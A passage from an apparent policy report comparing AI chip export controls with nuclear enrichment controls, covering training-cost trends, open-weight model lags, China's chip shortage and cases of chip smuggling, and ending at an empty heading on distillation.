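The argument about weights also applies only to weights that somebody releases or steals. Leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, and a government can cut off that access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the United States did this. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, one of these developers, that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could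 not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1.

The owner of a finished model can therefore easily stop others from using it, as long as the owner keeps the weights. The French president responded that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Governments that want their own enrichment plants have the same worry about foreign fuel.

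British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed models that month. In a test involving 41 software flaws, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not have used all of those models' abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. Keeping weights secret still withholds valuable capabilities, but a model with released weights can already break into a weakly defended network.

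### Whether enriched uranium is scarce by nature

AI Frontiers rejected the nuclear framework in June 2025, mainly because, in its view, AI has no input that can be withheld the way enriched uranium or plutonium can. It describes nuclear technology as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise says fission requires rare materials.

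This premise is mostly wrong about uranium. Natural uranium is cheap by the standards of a weapons programme. According to World Nuclear Association figures, 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for at least one bomb, takes about 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium. That would cost about $800,000 at the average price American utilities paid in 2025. By 1981 Libya had bought enough uranium concentrate, on paper, for roughly 300 bombs.

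Enriched uranium was scarce because few countries had a working plant and those that did would not sell to bomb-makers. Advanced chips are scarce for similar reasons, since few factories can make them and governments restrict their sale. In this respect the two are more alike than AI Frontiers suggests.

However, this correction does not make the comparison more encouraging for people who want to control chips. AI Frontiers calls the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. If Kemp is right, enrichment has not met that condition for decades, and most states have gone without nuclear weapons since then for political reasons. A similar result in AI would require governments to hold back from a technology that almost all of them want for their economies.

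#### How long chips will stay excludable

AI Frontiers also argues that control over chips is already weakening and will not last. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expects Chinese companies to reproduce the technology eventually. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips developers need.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, goes further. In April 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that compute was like enriched uranium. Huang replied, "We're not enriched uranium," and said that China could make chips itself. He argued that because China has plenty of electricity, it could make up for less advanced chips by using more of them. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States had, and noted that founders of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage.

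Nvidia would profit from selling to China, which is a reason to be cautious about Huang's account. He also said that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because the chips are better. China can evidently make AI chips, as he says, but that does not show it can make enough to replace the ones it cannot buy.

Supporters of control accept that their advantage may be temporary. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the nuclear model would be much less useful if more compute stopped producing better models, algorithms improved significantly, or developers could spread training across many sites. Ansari considers two scenarios, in which the concentration of chipmaking no longer gives governments enough influence by about 2032 or about 2036. Secure chips that record their own work could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread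 widely. These dates are rough, but if work began in 2026, the chips might not be widespread until after 2032.

### A general technology and the civilian boundary

AI Frontiers also objects that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. The article accepts that AI might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but says that more physics doctorates would too, and nobody regulates those like weapons.

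Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that capable models have a wider range of uses than enriched uranium, so the remaining question is how much harm controls would do. A government can keep track of uranium without knowing what people do with the electricity generated from it, but inspectors may need information about a data centre's customers' work to find out whether it is training a forbidden model. Sastry and colleagues would therefore limit regulation to large concentrations of specialised chips. This would spare most users but leave out dangerous systems that need little compute.

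Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a sharp boundary between civilian and military use and that AI has none, because a system that helps chemists develop medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI but overstate how clear the nuclear boundary is. A reactor that runs on imported fuel is easy to tell from a bomb programme, but an enrichment plant is not, because the same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs.

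The nuclear boundary is clear mainly for countries that agree not to enrich. Countries that use foreign AI models without training their own are a rough equivalent, but a customer can misuse a model directly, while reactor fuel needs further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb with it.

### Whether the value of AI comes all at once

According to an article in AI Frontiers, the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as it does with engines or aircraft. A future superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, might be an exception, according to the article.

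This describes bombs well but not enrichment, because enrichment capacity, like compute, comes in larger and smaller amounts. Iran had no bomb in early 2025, yet its growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% gave it bargaining power and led Israel and the United States to attack it.

The fact that compute gains value gradually can also be an argument for controls. If every additional chip helps, reducing a rival's supply does some good even when it cannot prevent the rival from building capable models, whereas if only the first bomb mattered, a policy that slowed a country down would fail once the country built one. Patel used this argument against Huang, saying that he was not claiming there was a "key threshold of compute". He said that more chips would let China train better models and run more copies of them, and that a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand.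 Huang, who criticized the uranium comparison, did argue from a threshold, saying that China already had enough compute for the dangers Patel described.

The two sides disagree less about the purpose of controls than their language suggests. AI Frontiers says export controls give governments time before competitors catch up, and that governments must decide how to use it. Sastry and colleagues say controls on compute may delay others from obtaining a capability but not prevent it. AI Frontiers concludes that governments should stop trying to copy the nuclear regime, while Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should use the delay to prepare their defences.

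### Disputes about facts and disputes about comparison

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. Researchers can find out how many chips China makes, how quickly openly released models catch up with closed ones, and whether secure monitoring of chips works. They can also check claims about nuclear history, such as the supposed scarcity of enriched uranium.

Other disagreements would remain, because the participants compare different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called such comparisons "stupid", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He told Patel that the same reasoning could apply to ordinary processors, or even electricity. Amodei is thinking of the worst someone might do with a chip, while Huang is thinking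 of what most buyers do with it. Both men also have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants customers in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Sastry and colleagues compare how people produce the two technologies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares their consequences, because both could cause irreversible catastrophes. This resemblance may justify taking AI very seriously, but it is not evidence that controlling chips would work.

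AI Frontiers recommends other examples to follow, such as the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero still want to limit who can build the most advanced AI models, but they put more emphasis on rules of behaviour. They cite the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. Both articles assume that AI will spread, so they look for precedents in fields where the technology is already widespread.

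The uranium comparison may also be popular because it is convenient. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments keep focusing on compute because officials can inspect and license chips under existing export controls. That is a reason to look harder at algorithms and data, but it does not show that compute is unimportant.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use its vocabulary to describe rivalry between states, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. One failed policy was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and countries that import chips could see controls on AI in the same way.

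This defence works for research but not for every policy based on that research. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with internationally certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The plan would work only if countries wanted the chips enough to accept inspection and could not get them, or good enough substitutes, anywhere else.

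## 2020 to 2026: the cost of training frontier AI models and of matching older ones

How much a country needs the most advanced chips depends on which models it wants to match. Training a model as good as this year's best takes more compute than ever, while the compute needed to match one from a few years ago has fallen sharply. Few developers publish their costs, so most current figures are estimates by Epoch AI, the research group that also counted the world's AI chips.

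### The price of computation

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The price of computation, AI's unit cost, has therefore fallen by about a third a year, and at that rate it would fall by 86% in five years. The price falls in steps because buyers switch to new chips a generation at a time. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

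As with enrichment, the price of one unit keeps almost nobody out. Training is expensive because a run needs so many units, and export controls stop some buyers from getting the best chips at any price.

### The largest training runs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. They studied 45 models that were among the ten largest at release. According to Epoch AI, the estimate covers the electricity for the final training run and the value that the chips, servers and connecting hardware lost during it. When the researchers instead priced the runs at cloud rental rates for chips, costs were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year. They expected the rental method to overstate the cost, because most leading developers own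 their chips or negotiate private deals.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Its other estimates imply a similar rate of about 3.4-fold, because training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year.

Reports of the cost of individual runs are rarer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If costs grew 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year from $100 million in 2023, the largest run of 2026 would cost between $1.4 billion and $4.3 billion. Such extrapolations are uncertain, since the high estimate is about three times the low one after only three years.

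The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 500 trillion trillion operations, according to Epoch AI. It was still the largest known in mid-2026, by which time the record would have been several times higher if the trend had continued. Developers may have trained bigger models without saying so, or growth may have slowed.

Growth will have to slow eventually. Epoch AI expects its trends to continue until 2030, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest runs would then use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. But if costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $100 million, a single run in 2030 would cost about $640 billion. Chip supply is another limit, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, their share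 of new supply doubles each year.

### What the final run leaves out

Before a final training run, a developer pays researchers to test many designs on smaller models, and most of those tests never lead to a product. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. For leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff were the largest expenses. Electricity, which dominated the cost of enrichment by diffusion, was a much smaller expense.

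A company's total spending on compute is even larger, because it also covers running models for customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending in that quarter was more than twice the higher estimate for the largest training run of 2026.

Training a frontier model also requires a data centre. The largest known one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard for comparison, according to Epoch AI's trends page. Nvidia's recent B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s and costs roughly $40,000, so the same capacity in B300s would cost about $24 billion for the chips alone. Building a data centre of this size takes about two years, and the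 computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

A developer can rent part of a data centre or spread its cost over several models, so the full cost should not be counted against a single training run. But a newcomer that wants to match the leaders needs access to a data centre on this scale. A competitive enrichment plant costs much less, at $2 billion to $5 billion.

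### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a much lower figure, $5.6 million. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, gave a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a blog post by the hardware company Introl. The $5.6 million is based on a price of about $2 per chip-hour.

The published figure is a plausible price for renting the chips for the final run. It is only chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments and failed attempts. It also applies only if enough chips were available to rent. DeepSeek completed the main part of the training in less than two months, which would have required about 2,000 chips running continuously. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so buying them would have cost tens of millions, perhaps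 ten times the published figure.

Kemp's $20 million estimate for a small centrifuge plant has the same weakness. DeepSeek's figure is stronger evidence in one respect, because DeepSeek actually trained the model. A team that already has the expertise and the chips can do the final training run for that amount.

The figure also gives a rough check on the cost of larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1, a model DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 trillion trillion operations in all. Grok 4 took about 125 times as many. At DeepSeek's price per operation, Grok 4's final run would have cost around $700 million, which is closer to the slower of the two growth trends.

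### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls because chips get cheaper and because researchers find training methods that need less computation for the same result. The second effect is larger but harder to measure.

Early examples from Pilz and colleagues suggest how fast the cost of matching an older model usually falls. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an average fall of 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the model's cost two years earlier, a fall of about threefold a year.

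Estimates of the effect of better methods alone vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a 2024 study's range of 2-fold to 6-fold. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates near the bottom of the wider range. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) calculated about threefold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not of training them.

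The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the least compute that any model so far has needed to reach each level of ability, and measures how quickly that minimum falls. The weighted average decline is about 60-fold a year, but the median is 16-fold.

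Some pairs of models do show falls of this size. In January 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Grok 4 had scored 147 half a year earlier with about 86 times as much training compute. But Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for that score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150 with an estimated eighth of the compute. The 86-fold difference therefore reflects Grok 4's heavy use of compute as well as progress between the two releases.

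Short intervals make the problem worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless direct comparisons could produce an apparent improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. That figure comes from assuming that a fivefold saving in one month will repeat every month.

Imitation may also explain part of the fall in cost. Later developers know which approaches worked, and some may have trained their models on the leaders' outputs. A high rate of decline is therefore a fair description of the cost of catching up, but a poor measure of how much training methods have improved.

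#### Savings that favour large budgets

Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to developers adopting the transformer (the design behind current language models) and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save much more in large training runs than in small ones.

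Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an imaginary method that doubles efficiency in a tiny experiment but multiplies it a thousandfold in a run about the size of a modern frontier model's. A university laboratory that adopted this method would hardly notice the difference. If most progress is like this, matching a large old model still gets cheaper quickly, because the newcomer's run is also fairly large. But researchers with very small budgets benefit much less and cannot easily discover such methods, because the savings do not appear in runs they can afford.

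### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain how falling and rising costs fit together. Their model has two steps:

compute = f_h(investment)

performance = f_a(compute) = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h describes how much computation a dollar buys, and f_a describes how well a model trained with that computation performs. Both improve over time, so a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and can train a better model on a fixed budget (the performance effect).

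The same improvement produces both effects, and they reach everyone at once. If a new capability needs a certain level of performance, the richest developer reaches that level first, a medium-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the richest developer has moved on to something better. Cheaper training therefore spreads old capabilities without necessarily letting anyone catch up.

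In a hypothetical five-year example of how the two costs can diverge, a leading model costs $100 million to train at the start, and the leader increases its own spending 3.5-fold a year. If computation gets 1.49 times cheaper each year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the cost of matching that first model falls 4.47-fold a year.

| Year | Cost of matching the first model | Cost of the leader's newest model |
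|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $4.3 billion |
| 4 | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| 5 | $56,000 | $53 billion |

After five years, a small company could afford to train a model that only the leader could have trained at the start. A developer that still had $100 million would get as much from it as $178 billion would have bought in the first year. But the leader would get the same savings and spend 525 times as much, so it would be further ahead than ever.

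The entry cost in this example depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If methods improve only twofold a year, matching the first model costs about $425,000 after five years. At MIRI's median of 16-fold a year, it would cost $13, and at 60-fold, about two cents. Training a model to match GPT-4 for $13 five years after GPT-4's release is implausible, so the two higher rates can describe at most a short period of catching up.

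Spending is also only a rough guide to usefulness. Returns usually diminish, so 525 times as much money does not produce a model that is 525 times better. Some tasks also have a performance ceiling, which lets followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little for a richer developer to improve.

The leaders have other advantages. They have been publishing less about their methods, so rivals do not get every improvement as soon as the leaders do. Google and some other large companies design their own chips. Where buyers want the best product available, a small lead can be worth a great deal.

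Based on their model, Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the AI systems of the largest spenders, and to become available to more people as training gets cheaper. Governments can therefore watch a few companies for early warning, but they have limited time to prepare before others can develop the same capabilities.

### How far open-weight models trail

That time is shorter when a developer publishes a model's weights. An open-weight model's lag behind the best closed models measures how long a capability takes to become free to download.

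Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months therefore depends on which closed models the open models are compared with.

Estimates for particular models and skills are mostly longer:

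| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to May 2026 | general capability | 4 months on average |
| American government, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | about 8 months |
| British government, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The American evaluator is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is AISI, the AI Security Institute. The October estimate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is the most recent. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap in cyberattack skills. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

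These lags are somewhat shorter than in the five-year example, where a developer that always spent a tenth as much as the leader would trail by about ten months. Kimi K2.5 was trained with an estimated one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute and came within two points of GPT-5's score in under six months. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the comparison suggests that followers benefit from something besides cheaper chips and published methods, possibly distillation (training on the leader's outputs).

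A lag of several months matters more when the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyberattack skills it had seen, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Network defenders then had roughly half a year to prepare for attackers using open-weight models with similar skills.

### China's shortage of chips

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and export controls on chips have had little effect on how soon China matches older models. The controls have had a much clearer effect on how much computing power China has.

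*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye measured the site's rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They identified which buildings were running from signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower, and combined all this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

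This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 5% using the trends page's higher figure for that capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another, larger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, around a tenth of Colossus 2.

A shortage of good chips seems to be a bigger obstacle for China than money. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei cannot make enough good chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's output, but with less than 4% of the total computing power. Chinese factories cannot get the machines that print the finest circuits, and they make too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Smuggled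 chips, which may account for about a third of China's computing power according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), have reduced the shortage but not ended it.

#### Running models and training them

The shortage affects training more than everyday use. If Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move data to and from memory at about the same speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a model writes its answers, so Huawei's chips are a much better value for that work than for training.

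SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, reported that most of DeepSeek's traffic ran on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. TechNode (2026) later reported, in September, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and had no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make twice that number of 950DTs this year.

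In early December, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. DeepSeek said the software was already handling large-scale user traffic, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). China can therefore serve a popular model on its own chips, even if it cannot yet make enough of them to replace Nvidia's.

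Chinese companies can also train models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Even Huawei's limited output in 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, hundreds of times what DeepSeek needed to train V3. The chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese companies to match the largest American training runs, but it does not stop them from matching American models from a year or two earlier.

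### Beside enrichment and gene sequencing

The three costs have moved very differently in the two technologies.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | price of an SWU fell about 3.5% a year from 1985 to 2025 | falls about 33% a year |
| Entry cost | fell about 8% a year from K-25 to Kemp's 2014 estimate | falls about 78% a year, on the example's assumptions |
| Frontier cost | billions of dollars in the 1940s and today | rises about 3.5-fold a year |

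The cost of a minimal route to highly enriched uranium fell about 370-fold in the seven decades between K-25 and Kemp's estimate. Under the assumptions in the five-year example, the cost of matching an AI model falls by the same factor in four years. Most of the fall in enrichment costs came from one invention, the centrifuge. No single invention since the transformer has had a comparable effect in AI, but many smaller improvements have kept lowering the cost of matching a model.

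Gene sequencing is a closer match for the entry cost of AI. Reading a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the early 2020s, an average fall of more than 40% a year. But the task stayed the same, and once a laboratory can read a genome accurately, a richer one can read more genomes but not read each one much better. Cheaper machines therefore gave ordinary laboratories most of what the leaders had. AI has no such ceiling yet, and its leaders have spent what they saved from falling costs, and a great deal more, on better models.

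A government that can make weapons-grade uranium does not need a better centrifuge to get a bomb. But a government that trains its own equivalent of GPT-4 in 2026 has a model far weaker than those anyone can download. The benefit depends on whether the government wanted to keep up with the leaders or only to do a specific task that GPT-4 could already do.

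## 2022 to 2026: smuggled chips, copied models and stolen secrets in AI

Chinese AI companies have the money for advanced chips, but American law stops them from buying most of the best ones. Khan's customers similarly had money for centrifuges but no lawful seller. But a company that wants a rival's AI has more options than Libya had. Besides smuggling equipment and recruiting people who know how to use it, the company can train its own model on answers from the rival's model, or try to steal the rival's model.

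### The chip controls and their state in December 2026

Since October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send China AI chips above a certain performance, or the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules that October. Nvidia then designed the H20. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time the department restricted that chip too, in April 2025.

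Both governments have since changed course. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for licences to export the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

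The Chinese government had been holding back large imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the government was keeping out nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary,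 gives the threshold as 12 million units of the bureau's performance measure. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but would need more than 50 years for a run as large as Grok 4's.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. It also leaves Chinese companies free to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

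The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that chips sent to these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's May guidance (2026) had concentrated on buyers whose parent company was in China or another embargoed country, so an exporter had to know who really owned a company in Singapore.

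At the same time, the bureau abolished its export-control category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, in a rule that nobody enforced. The United States now has detailed export controls on chips but no general category for weights, although in June 2026 it stopped Anthropic from providing two models to foreigners.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

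Trading in smuggled chips is not a crime in China, so some sellers advertise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, listings for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

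Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. The researchers listed every publicly alleged diversion of chips from legal buyers, adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, and then guessed what share of all diversion had become public. Their central guess was 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The first method gave a median equivalent to 530,000 H100s, and the second gave 700,000.

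| Estimate by | Period | Smuggled into China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | equivalent of 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | equivalent of 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | to late 2026 | chips using over 1.5 gigawatts | none given |

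The first three estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its second method from CNAS. SemiAnalysis relies mostly on private data that it sells to subscribers. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of a data centre's other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about a million H100s, or somewhat more if many of the chips are newer. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, since it includes most of another year.

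Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger gap for Taiwan, where China reports 75 times as much server trade as Taiwan does. Part of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server. The figures also include ordinary servers, which do not need to be smuggled. Prices are stronger evidence. The servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers cost that much.

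Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times what the server maker charged. Khan's buyers also paid well over the usual price for centrifuge parts. Both groups of customers could afford the goods and paid extra because they could not buy them openly, so the smuggling is evidence of an effective legal barrier rather than a cost barrier.

### Supermicro, Megaspeed and the prosecutions

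The chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions amount to about 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. Neither had led to a conviction when the list appeared in April 2026.

In the larger case, the Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which allegedly passed most of them on to China. Prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used so many servers itself. In the indictment, they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025.

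The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that uses public records to investigate illicit trade. The imports included at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible diversions. Bloomberg later reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reached a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed, according to *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (The Straits Times, 2026).

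On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a list of companies that need a licence to buy advanced American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

The case has also damaged Nvidia. Its board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive for 11 days in November over extramarital affairs, one of them with a former Megaspeed executive. The Justice Department, Congress and the board are investigating, and Nvidia denies that it allowed anyone to evade the controls. Huang had long said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China. When House investigators questioned him for nearly 12 hours on December 1, he mostly said that he did not know or could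 not recall, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

The better-proven cases are smaller. A plea agreement over Hao Global, a trading company, covers 1,776 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's total. Another order, for 2,400 chips worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still lists the chips as smuggled.

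Prosecutions mostly come after the chips have gone, but they can still expose earlier deals and frighten other suppliers. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

### Distillation and the argument about it

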